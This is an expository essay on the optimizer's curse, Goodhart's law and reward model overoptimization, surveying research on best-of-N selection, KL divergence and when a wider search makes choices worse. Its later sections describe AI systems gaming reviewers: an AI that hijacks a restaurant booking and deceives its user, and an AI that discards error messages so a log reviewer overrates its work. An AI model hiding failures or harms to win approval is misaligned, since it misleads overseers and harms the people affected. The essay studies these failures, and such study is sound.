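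The optimizer's curse resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an oil field is worth, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. In an auction, competition selects among different bidders' estimates, whereas the optimizer's curse arises when one decision maker selects among their own. The remedies are similar. The tutorial *Bayesian Estimation in Common-Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* advises bidders to value the item on the assumption that their own estimate is the highest, and to lower their bids further when there are more competitors.

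The optimizer's curse also applies without a visible list of options, as when developers train a planner on past approval.

*Goodhart's law* is broader than both curses. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now apply the law to almost any measure that stops working once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

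| Kind | What goes wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it | Of several equally good plans, the directors choose the one they happen to overrate |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary cases | Shorter waits usually mean better care, but the shortest waits come from three-minute appointments |
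| Causal | Someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal | A more confident tone in the summary raises approval, and the plan stays the same |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure | A company that sells ranking software learns which phrases the directors like |

The optimizer's curse is a regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact. Armstrong's siren world is an adversarial case, because a secretly evil AI designed it. His marketing worlds are closer to the extremal form, because they score so high only when everything in them is devoted to impressing the inspector.

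Yudkowsky combines the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law in what he calls *Goodhart's Curse*. If a powerful AI searches for plans that score high on a measure of what people value, it will tend to find plans that the measure rates too highly, even if the measure is accurate for most plans. A more powerful AI searches more plans and can find smaller flaws in the measure. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly when this happens, and that in some simple cases picking the plan with the highest score is still the best strategy.

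### When the top-rated plan is still the best bet

The simplest such case is the one in which all estimates are equally noisy, the errors follow a bell curve, and nothing besides the scores distinguishes the options. Shrinkage then keeps the options in the same order, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value. A wider search makes the disappointment larger, but it also finds better options. With the standard deviations for titotal's well-evidenced charities, 100 for true values and 50 for errors, the averages are:

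| Charities compared | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 | 138 | 34 |
| 100 | 280 | 224 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 362 | 290 | 72 |

Someone who compares a thousand charities instead of ten saves about twice as many lives, though the result also falls short of the estimate by about twice as much. Larger errors would shrink the gains, but a wider search would never make the average result worse if the errors followed a bell curve and were equally noisy for every charity. A wider search can make the average result worse if extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

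If the directors' scores were all equally noisy in this way, the directors should still approve the top-rated plan, but prepare for worse results than its summary describes. If they rejected it because it probably looks better than it is, they would end up with a worse plan on average.

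## Measuring how hard a search selects

Someone who compares a thousand charities searches harder than someone who compares ten. Either search is harder to compare with an agent that shows one plan and revises it twice, or with a planner trained on years of ratings. Researchers measure selection pressure by the number of candidates, in bits, or by KL divergence. These measures are easy to convert between for best-of-N. When nobody can count the candidates, only bits and KL divergence apply.

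### Candidates and bits

The number of candidates, N, is the simplest measure. For the recovery agent that chose among ten plans, N was 10.

Yudkowsky proposed bits as a measure in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. He finds the fraction of all possible results that are at least as good as the search's result, by the standard the search used, and takes the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. A result in the top half gets one bit, one in the top quarter gets two, and one in the top thousandth gets about ten. The best of N random candidates usually comes from around the top 1/N of what the planner could have proposed, so best-of-N counts as log₂ N bits, and each doubling of N adds one bit.

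When people choose plans by their summaries, approval scores determine how strong the selection is. Ten bits of selection therefore means that only about one plan in a thousand would score as high as the chosen plan, but its true value could still be low.

Bits can also measure selection when there is no list of candidates. A reviewer who would be satisfied by one draft in twenty, and keeps asking until they get one, applies 4.3 bits of selection. If the secondhand figure is right and Claude Code users accept 61% of plans, they apply about 0.7 bits.

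A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and depends mostly on the size of the problem. The objection has some merit, because if absurd plans were added until they made up half of the reference distribution, every sensible plan would score one bit higher even though nobody had searched harder. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, also starts from a default distribution, which describes what would happen if nobody acted or if they took some standard action. Another commenter distinguishes power, which shows in the results, from effort, which depends on how the search works. In those terms, bits measure power and N measures effort.

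### KL divergence

Bits describe one result. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how much selection changes the whole mix of plans by comparing each plan's probability after selection with its probability in the reference distribution.

In the earlier hospital example, five rounds of training on approval changed the shares of clinic plans and department rankings from 90% and 10% to 22% and 78%. Rankings became 7.8 times as common, and clinic plans became 0.24 times as common. The natural logarithms of these two ratios are 2.05 and −1.41. KL is their average, weighted by the new shares:

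KL = 0.78 × 2.05 + 0.22 × (−1.41) = 1.29

The unit is the *nat*, which equals 1.44 bits. KL is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favors plans that the planner would rarely have proposed before.

For best-of-N, imagine all the plans the planner could propose, sorted by approval, and give each a rank u between 0 for the least liked and 1 for the most liked. A single random draft is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that all N drafts rank below u is u^N, so the winner's rank has probability density N u^(N−1). A single draft has density 1 everywhere, so N u^(N−1) is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The average of its natural logarithm among the winners is:

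KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

| Candidates (N) | Bits (log₂ N) | KL in nats | Half of all winners come from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.40 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 0.069% |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 12.82 | 0.00007% |

Going from ten candidates to a million takes 100,000 times as many drafts but only multiplies the KL by about nine.

The KL column is lower than the bits column, even after converting units, because the best of ten drafts falls outside the top tenth about 35% of the time. A reviewer who accepted only plans from the top tenth would produce a KL of 2.30 nats, which is the full 3.3 bits.

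### Where the winners come from

The last column of the table matters most for reviewers. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-N depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. If a reward model is wrong only about the top 0.1%, the mistake can affect at most 1% of choices with ten candidates, 6% with 64, and 63% with a thousand.

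So a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the winners. Suppose the hospital directors test a reward model on a thousand random plans and find that it badly overrates only one, which gets the highest score. They could reasonably call the model 99.9% accurate. But if they then repeatedly use it to pick the highest-scoring of a thousand new plans, they will usually pick a badly overrated one. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues where a larger N led to worse choices, the scores' rank accuracy, a measure of how well they order candidates overall, was still 0.83.

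Such failures were rare in real data, however. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers to each question, and found failures at the top only in code generation. Ordinary rank accuracy and a statistic based on the highest scores were about equally good at predicting where limiting N would help, so average accuracy seems to be a decent guide when N is small. But 32 answers per question are too few to show much about the top 0.1%, and Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that a rising curve keeps rising beyond the number of candidates tested.

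### The experiment with a "gold" model

Measuring how true value changes as a search selects more strongly takes a great many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true values.

The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and labeled the better answer in each pair. Gao and his coauthors trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. They then searched for answers that the proxies scored highly, both by best-of-N and by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. They used the gold model to check how good those answers were.

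With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the search pushed the proxy score up. Two formulas fit the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of KL:

Best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gold score starts at zero. The constants α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method. Roughly, α reflects what selection gains and β reflects how fast the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For example, if the best number of candidates were ten, the gain would be gone at about 740 candidates.

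Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they already had.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. That threshold probably doesn't apply everywhere, since the recovery agent's reward model helped after training on only 1,130 human comparisons.

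The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about summaries because the gold model reads the same text as the proxy. In the hospital example, the gold model would be like a more careful director who reads the same half-page. If the half-page doesn't convey the loss of near-miss reports, both directors will miss it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can differ from what people want, and that their setup doesn't capture this gap. They measured what goes wrong when a search exploits the flaws in a learned copy of a reviewer, and the harms that the original reviewer would miss are additional.

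They also found that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to produce the same gain, or the same damage. Training can add to KL by changing an answer in ways that don't affect its score, such as swapping one greeting for another. A small, well-aimed change can still matter a lot. KL works better for comparing earlier and later stages of the same method.

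### What later work kept and revised

The rise and fall also appears when answers are checked against known solutions instead of scored by a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small language model attempted each question many times, and a reward model chose among the attempts. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 attempts. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

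Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the true score in best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Its measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

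Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL that the search may use, the achievable gain grows roughly like:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

They tested how the gain depends on M, using a much larger gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates. The rule fit well, but for their smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fit almost equally well. Either way, the gain from extra feedback grows slowly. In their theory, the KL should grow at the same rate as ln M, because searching harder than that risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. For best-of-N, this means collecting about ten times as many comparisons before considering ten times as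 many candidates.

### Why the number of drafts can mislead

**Near-duplicate drafts add little selection.** The KL formula is accurate only if the planner rarely drafts the same plan twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is otherwise only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However many drafts it makes, the KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, because selection can at most double the probability of the better output. Similarly, if a thousand drafts all rank hospital departments and have slightly different bonuses, choosing among them involves much less selection among plans than N = 1,000 suggests.

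But reviewers score summaries, and nearly identical plans can have very different summaries. If the thousand drafts all describe the same ranking in different words, the search can select hard for persuasive wording.

**Training a planner on approval is a form of selection that happens before anyone asks for a plan.** If directors always preferred rankings, they would have to compare 14 or 15 drafts from the untrained hospital planner to get a ranking as often as the trained planner proposes one in a single draft.

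Developers sometimes train models on the winners of best-of-N. Meta did this as part of training Llama 2, as Beirami and colleagues mention, so even a single answer from that model reflects earlier selection.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a more general way to convert training into an equivalent number of candidates, N. They let N vary randomly around a chosen average and show that the result nearly matches ideal training with a limit on KL. For the same average proxy score, the two differ by at most 0.007 nats. By their formula, ideal training that reached 5 nats would select about as hard as choosing from 400 candidates every time. Real training tends to use KL less efficiently, so its equivalent number is probably smaller.

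**Each round of revision adds selection pressure.** Suppose the directors raise three objections, one after another, and one in four random drafts would satisfy each objection. If the objections are independent, one random draft in 64 would satisfy all three. The planner uses the directors' comments to satisfy all three in three revisions, so the directors see four drafts but apply six bits of selection.

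A reviewer who learns something between rounds can offset some of the pressure. The closest experiments retrain reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected fresh labels from a gold model before each of four rounds of training. The reward models became harder to exploit, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth in every version they tried. A director who talks to a nurse between drafts resembles a retrained reward model. If the director instead asks the same questions each time, the planner can learn to give satisfactory answers without fixing anything else.

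**A planner that can predict the directors' scores can select internally.** It might consider a thousand half-page summaries, estimate how the directors would score each one, and show them only the best. Because its predictions would be imperfect, this selection would be somewhat weaker than having the directors read all thousand. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover models that actively manipulate the reward model, because the models they studied weren't capable of it. They warned that their formulas might break down for models that are.

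In principle, bits would still capture internal selection, because they depend on how unusual the result is, not on how many drafts anyone saw. But calculating them requires knowing how often the planner would have proposed such a well-liked plan if approval had played no part. There may be no practical way to find that out for a planner that has learned from approval throughout its training.

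## When more search makes the chosen plan worse

Ten bits of selection can give the hospital directors a plan far better or far worse than a random draft. Yudkowsky left open exactly when Goodhart's Curse applies, but researchers have worked out several cases. In some, the chosen plan is worse than a random draft, while in others a wide search only does worse than a narrow one, and its plan is still no worse than a random draft.

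### A straight-line model

The simplest case assumes that hidden harm is the only thing separating approval from true value:

V = A − H

It also assumes that A and H are *jointly normal*. Each follows a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud around a straight line. We can then split hidden harm into a part that moves with approval and a leftover part that doesn't:

H = average H + β × (A − average A) + leftover

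β = Cov(A, H) / Var(A)

Var(A) is the variance of A, the square of its standard deviation. Cov(A, H) is the covariance, which is positive if plans with above-average approval tend to have above-average hidden harm. This choice of β leaves no correlation between the leftover and A, and for jointly normal quantities that makes the two independent. Choosing plans by their approval therefore does nothing to the leftover, which still averages zero. Subtracting H from A gives the average true value of plans with a given score:

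average V at score A = average V + (1 − β) × (A − average A)

A search for high scores raises A, so it lowers V exactly when β is greater than 1, that is, when Cov(A, H) is greater than Var(A). Each extra point of approval then brings more than one extra point of hidden harm. For hidden harm to grow as the search widens, Cov(A, H) only has to be positive.

For a numerical example, let A be a plan's visible benefit minus its describable harm, as in the hospital table. Benefit and describable harm are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, so Var(A) is 2. Hidden harm, H, has a correlation of 0.5 with visible benefit and is unrelated to describable harm, so Cov(A, H) is half of H's standard deviation. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average, or 4.58 points.

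| Standard deviation of H | Cov(A, H) | β | Change in V from choosing the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +3.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | −6.9 |

The correlation is the same in every row, but the amount by which plans differ in hidden harm changes. The search backfires only when plans differ more than four times as much in hidden harm as in visible benefit. True values in the last row have a standard deviation of 9.6, so a loss of 6.9 points makes the chosen plan only about 0.7 standard deviations worse than average.

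The three hospital plans are too few to form a bell curve, but the same comparison gives the right answer for them. The variance of their approval scores is 117, which is less than the scores' covariance with hidden harm, 200, so the directors do worse than chance. If losing near-miss reports does 20 points of harm instead of 40, the covariance falls to 100 and the directors do slightly better than chance.

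This model has no turning point, because more candidates always help if β is below 1 and hurt from the start if it is above 1. In the last row of the table, choosing the best of only ten candidates lowers V by 3.3. The model therefore can't explain why quality first rose and then fell in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

It also sets a demanding condition, because Cov(A, H) exceeds Var(A) exactly when approval and true value are negatively correlated, meaning that reviewers on average prefer worse plans. Directors in that position would do better to carry out the plan they like least. That can happen, but it doesn't describe the recovery agent, whose reward model led to choices that judges preferred after seeing the complete record of its actions. If the strong conclusion applied only to reviewers who tend to prefer worse plans, it would be much less worrying.

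### Reviewers who are right on average

Reviewers can also prefer better plans on average and still choose badly from a large number. Gui and colleagues show how this depends on the errors behind the very highest scores. They start with the assumption that the error is independent of true value, and that true value has an upper and a lower limit. The outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

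- With bell-curve errors, more candidates keep helping, and the chosen plan approaches the best possible quality.
- With Laplace errors, the gain levels off somewhere between average and best. A *Laplace distribution* has thicker tails than a bell curve, and in those tails each further point of error is less likely than the last by a constant factor.
- With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme mistakes are far more common, the quality of the chosen plan eventually returns to the average.

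A very high score can mean that the plan is very good or that the reviewer made a very large mistake. If the plan is one point better, the mistake needed to explain the score is one point smaller. When the reviewer's errors follow a bell curve, that one point matters more as scores rise, because an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9. When the errors are heavy-tailed, errors of 99 and 100 are about equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of how good the plan is.

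The table shows this for an invented set of plans, half good (V = 1) and half bad (V = 0), with errors that are typically about one point. The heavy-tailed column uses a standard example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the last column, errors follow a bell curve but are twice as large for bad plans as for good ones.

| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Bell curve, larger errors for bad plans |
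|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% | almost 0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% | almost 0% |

*Chance that a plan with this score is good*

Heavy tails alone don't make the chosen plan worse than a random one in the long run. They do remove the benefit of searching, and a reviewer who chooses from a thousand candidates may do worse than one who chooses from twenty.

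In the last column, however, a plan that scores 5 is almost certainly bad, even though good plans score higher on average. Gui and colleagues prove that when bell-curve errors are largest at one level of quality, a wide enough search picks a plan at that level. If that level is below average, the search does worse than choosing at random. Yudkowsky's ten actions are an example, because the five bad ones had much noisier estimates.

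More search can make the chosen plan worse even without larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe a worst case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, differing only in how thick their tails are. If the tails are thickest among the worst options, and there is no limit to how bad an option can be, selecting ever more strongly makes the result worse without limit.

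### Why hidden harm fits this pattern

Reviewers give low and fairly accurate scores to plans with describable harms, but they greatly overrate plans with large hidden harms. Scores for bad plans therefore range from very low to very high. Good plans have little hidden harm, so their scores stay closer to their true value. As a result, errors are largest among bad plans, even if every reviewer is careful.

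The proof by Gui and colleagues fits hidden harm imperfectly. It assumes that errors at each level of quality follow a bell curve centered on zero, so bad plans are underrated as often as they are overrated, but hidden harm only makes approval too high. The paper also gives a result that assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. If plans are simply good or bad, the quality of the top-scoring plans depends on how often good plans reach those scores compared with bad ones. If only bad plans reach them, a wide search will pick a bad plan.

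That was true in the earlier example of 100 plans, where ten plans with a hidden harm scored higher than all the others. The strong conclusion therefore holds only if plans with a hidden harm outscore the best harmless plans, which takes us back to premise 4.

### Tests on simulations and real answers

Gui and colleagues first checked their theory on simulated scores. They tried 162 combinations of error type, overall accuracy and distribution of true values, with up to 512 candidates. When true values were spread evenly over a limited range, bell-curve errors never led to a decline, but the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error did at every level of accuracy.

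Better overall accuracy delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation between scores and true values was 0.5, and at 32 when it was 0.95. The loss after the peak also shrank, from about 0.5 to about 0.3 standard deviations of true value.

In 12 further simulations, errors followed a bell curve, but their size varied with the quality of the option. When errors were larger for good options, adding candidates always improved the chosen option. When errors were larger for bad options, the chosen option's quality declined in four of six cases as candidates were added, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random choice. The other two cases, which had the highest accuracy, showed no decline with up to 512 candidates.

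El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that is much stricter than the simulation results. For one kind of heavy-tailed error, they calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. That is roughly the same as choosing the better of two plans. With a correlation of 0.95, their formula gives the top third, or about the best of three, but in the simulation quality kept improving up to 32 candidates. Much of the gap probably comes from the shape of the errors, which were symmetrical in the simulation but have a minimum and a long upper tail in their calculation. Hidden harm resembles the lopsided errors, so the simulation may underestimate the danger of searching more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule is an approximation for small errors, though, and I wouldn't use it to set a limit for a real committee.

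The tests on real answers were more reassuring. In one, Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems and 1,319 grade-school ones. Four reward models then scored the same fixed pool of answers. When given both the question and the answer, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear decline.

One reward model did get worse with more candidates when it saw the answer without the question. On the competition problems, its accuracy peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256. The unusual format may have contributed more to this decline than the missing question did. When Gui and colleagues restored the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, there was no longer a clear decline. The result is therefore doubtful evidence that a reviewer who is missing information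 chooses worse as the number of candidates grows.

Public data on 65 combinations of tasks and reward models showed six failures, all in code generation, in which the top-scoring programs were correct less often than average. One reward model did best when it chose between two programs. Others made the result worse even with only two to choose from, and the largest loss was 17 percentage points.

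The wrong programs that scored highest looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to include a description of what the code was for. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain repeated examples or checks of the code's behavior. Gui and colleagues caution that these are associations, so they don't show that the reward models gave programs higher scores for looking polished.

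These failures are weaker evidence for the tail theory than they seem. Four of the six reward models ranked correct programs above wrong ones less often than chance, and the other two were barely better. They resemble the reviewers in the straight-line model, who prefer worse plans on average. So the simulations show that a reviewer can be good overall but terrible at judging the top-scoring plans, but the public data contain no clear example.

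A test that finds no failures doesn't show that more search is safe. Even if only one score in 100,000 comes from a heavy-tailed error, those errors account for nearly all the top scores once there are enough candidates, and the chosen plan's quality falls back to the average. Hardly any test with 100 candidates would detect these errors.

### A race between good and bad answers

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a competition between correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. This depends mostly on which group scores higher on average when there are few candidates, and on which group produces more extreme scores when there are many.

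If both groups' scores follow bell curves, there are four possibilities, which Yano and colleagues call phases:

| | Correct answers' scores vary more | Incorrect answers' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy keeps improving | Accuracy improves, then declines |
| Incorrect answers score higher on average | Accuracy declines, then improves | Accuracy keeps declining |

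The top-right phase matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed, and it is the dangerous one for anyone who tests a system with few candidates and then uses it with many. Yano and colleagues estimate where the turn comes by calculating when the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one:

N ≈ exp(g² / 2d²)

In this formula, g is the gap between the two average scores, and d is the difference between the two standard deviations. If correct answers score two points higher on average, and the standard deviation is half a point larger for incorrect answers, the turn comes at about 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviation is one point larger, the turn comes at about seven. Small differences in spread can therefore determine whether a search of ordinary size is safe. The formula gives only a rough scale, not the best number of candidates.

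Whether a wider search helps or hurts depends on whether the reviewer gives its extreme scores to correct or incorrect answers. If correct answers receive them, adding more candidates keeps helping, even when the scores have heavy tails. Heavy tails in the distribution of all the scores together are therefore not enough to show that a wide search is dangerous.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems covered math, formal proofs and programming, and six reward models scored the answers. In 71% of cases, the scores met the conditions for the top-right phase. Even so, for the four reward models with full published results, overall accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates. With the best of these, accuracy rose from 33% with 32 candidates to 39% with 8,192.

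This is partly because the conditions describe what happens eventually, and the point where more search starts to make results worse may lie far beyond any practical search. A plain bell curve also fit many of the real scores poorly. But steady progress in the average can hide failures on particular problems. On the problems where Yano and colleagues saw accuracy decline, it fell from 16% to 5% with the same reward model.

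The same competition arises among the hospital directors' plans if "correct" means harmless and "incorrect" means secretly harmful. The directors are safe with a few candidates as long as harmless plans usually look better, but with thousands, they need the most impressive harmless plan to beat the most impressive harmful one. However, Yano and colleagues studied only problems with checkable answers and left open-ended tasks to future work.

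### Objectives that leave something out

All these results treat the reviewer's mistakes as random errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gets a similar result without any randomness. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, such as short waits, safe drugs and rested nurses, but limited resources keep them from having as much of everything as they like. An AI system receives an objective that counts only some of these attributes, then changes the world step by step to increase that objective.

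Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. The system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the process would not have finished.

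Suppose the hospital has 100 staff hours a week to divide between treating patients and investigating near-misses. True value is the natural logarithm of the treatment hours plus the natural logarithm of the investigation hours, so an extra hour of either kind of work adds more value when that work has fewer hours. The directors see only treatment. The planner starts with 20 hours of treatment and 80 of investigation.

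| Treatment hours | Investigation hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

At first the directors' preference for treatment raises true value, because the hospital was spending too much time on investigations. After the even split, every further gain in treatment lowers true value. How far it falls depends on how low investigation hours can go. If a law required at least ten hours, true value would never fall below 6.8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the final true value falls below any chosen level if the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough.

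The theorem depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- The objective must be continuous, and it must always increase when one of the counted attributes does. A hospital that stops caring about waits once they are under ten minutes doesn't meet this condition.
- The missing attributes must use resources that could otherwise improve the counted ones. If investigating near-misses also shortened waits, the planner would have no reason to cut it.
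- The process must reach a final state. A planner that compares ten drafts and stops may never leave the part of the table where true value is rising.

The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which summarizes the conference's reviews of the paper, raises the question of how well the results apply to current systems. It also describes the conditions as not very transparent, though it considers the reply on that point reasonable. For ordinary plans, the assumption about shared resources seems the most important. It makes premise 4 a question about budgets, because allowing a hidden harm increases the visible benefit when avoiding that harm takes time, money or staff that could go toward something the summary mentions.

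### How far this settles Yudkowsky's question

For best-of-N with independent drafts, Gui and colleagues give a nearly exact account of when more search makes the chosen plan worse. It depends on how average true value changes as the planner's possible plans are ranked from least to most approved. If that curve never turns down, adding candidates never makes the chosen plan worse on average. If it rises to a single peak and then falls through the highest rank, there is a best number of candidates, and any larger search does worse. As the number of candidates grows, the chosen plan's average value changes direction no more often than the curve does. These results don't require normal distributions or independent errors.

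In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that made people truly happy would do well on a measure of smiles, because happy people smile more than usual. But an AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, which involve no happiness. On the curve, average true value rises through most of the ranks and then drops near the top, because the outcomes with the very highest scores are worthless.

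Plotting the curve is difficult because it requires knowing the true value of the highest-scoring plans. Researchers could plot it for math problems and short programs, which come with known answers or tests. The hospital directors would have to carry out many of their highest-rated plans and wait years to learn how each one affected near-miss reports. The exact answer also assumes a fixed reviewer who scores independent drafts, so it doesn't directly cover a planner that revises one plan in response to objections, or one whose training on approval has already changed what it proposes.

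## Whether hiding a harm is easier than avoiding it

Nobody can plot that curve for hospital plans, so the argument depends on another reason to expect true value to drop among the plans people like best. That reason is premise 4, under which some plans get top scores because a hidden harm produces a visible benefit. People who doubt premise 4 think that a search for approval will usually find good plans, because making a good plan is easier than making a bad one look good.

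### Three ways to raise approval

Suppose the plan for evening appointments scores 30 and the planner needs 40. The planner could improve the plan, for instance by opening a second evening clinic, which would raise both the score and the plan's true value. It could instead conceal a harm, such as by dropping the sentence about staff who will have to work late, or oversell the benefits by promising to cut waits by a third when a fifth is more likely. Concealing and overselling don't improve the plan, so the extra ten points would all be evaluation error.

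Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines someone asking an AI to book a table at a restaurant that is full. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation but not the harm to the other customer, and gives a thumbs-up. In another version, the AI doesn't tell the user that the restaurant is full and oversells a different one until the user wants to eat there instead, which also earns a thumbs-up.

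People have a better chance of catching overselling than omissions. If a planner promises shorter waits, the directors can measure the waits six months later. But if it promised nothing about near-miss reports, they have no reason to check them.

### What reviewers reward when they see part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers train an AI on the judgments of people who see only part of what it does. In the paper's model, the reviewer reads something like a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and gives the score that would be right on average if that belief were correct.

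The reviewer's mistakes come in two forms. *Overestimation error* is the amount by which approval exceeds true value, and it counts as zero when approval is too low. *Underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues average each of them over everything that could happen when the AI works in a certain way, then compare that way of working with a reference, usually the best one available. They define two failures:

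- **Deceptive inflation:** the AI causes more overestimation than the reference and gets higher approval.
- **Overjustification:** the AI causes less underestimation than the reference, but its true value is lower.

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and a reviewer reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The AI can then try to install a toolkit, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can run this installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point. If the log contains nothing about the toolkit, the reviewer can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or just stopped after the driver.

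| Situation | What the AI does | True value | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit installs half the time; reviewer thinks a silent log hides a failure with 50% probability | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| | Installs, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Installs, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Toolkit installs one time in ten; reviewer thinks a silent log hides a failure with 90% probability | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |
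| | Installs, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| | Installs, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, logging errors is best, but hiding them gets more approval, which is an example of deceptive inflation. A visible failure scores −4, while a silent log scores −2 because the reviewer thinks the AI may simply have stopped.

In the second situation, the AI should stop after the driver, but the silent log then makes it look as if the AI is hiding a failure. Approval is highest if the AI attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, just so that the log shows an error. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

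More suspicion therefore does not always help. When the toolkit installs half the time, the AI logs errors if the reviewer's suspicion exceeds about 83%. When it installs one time in ten, no level of suspicion leads to the right choice, because the AI hides its errors below about 83% and runs the pointless installation above that.

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same log. They prove that if the way of working with the highest approval isn't the best one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the best one. Average approval minus average true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Switching from the best way of working to the most approved one raises approval and lowers true value, so this difference grows. That requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both.

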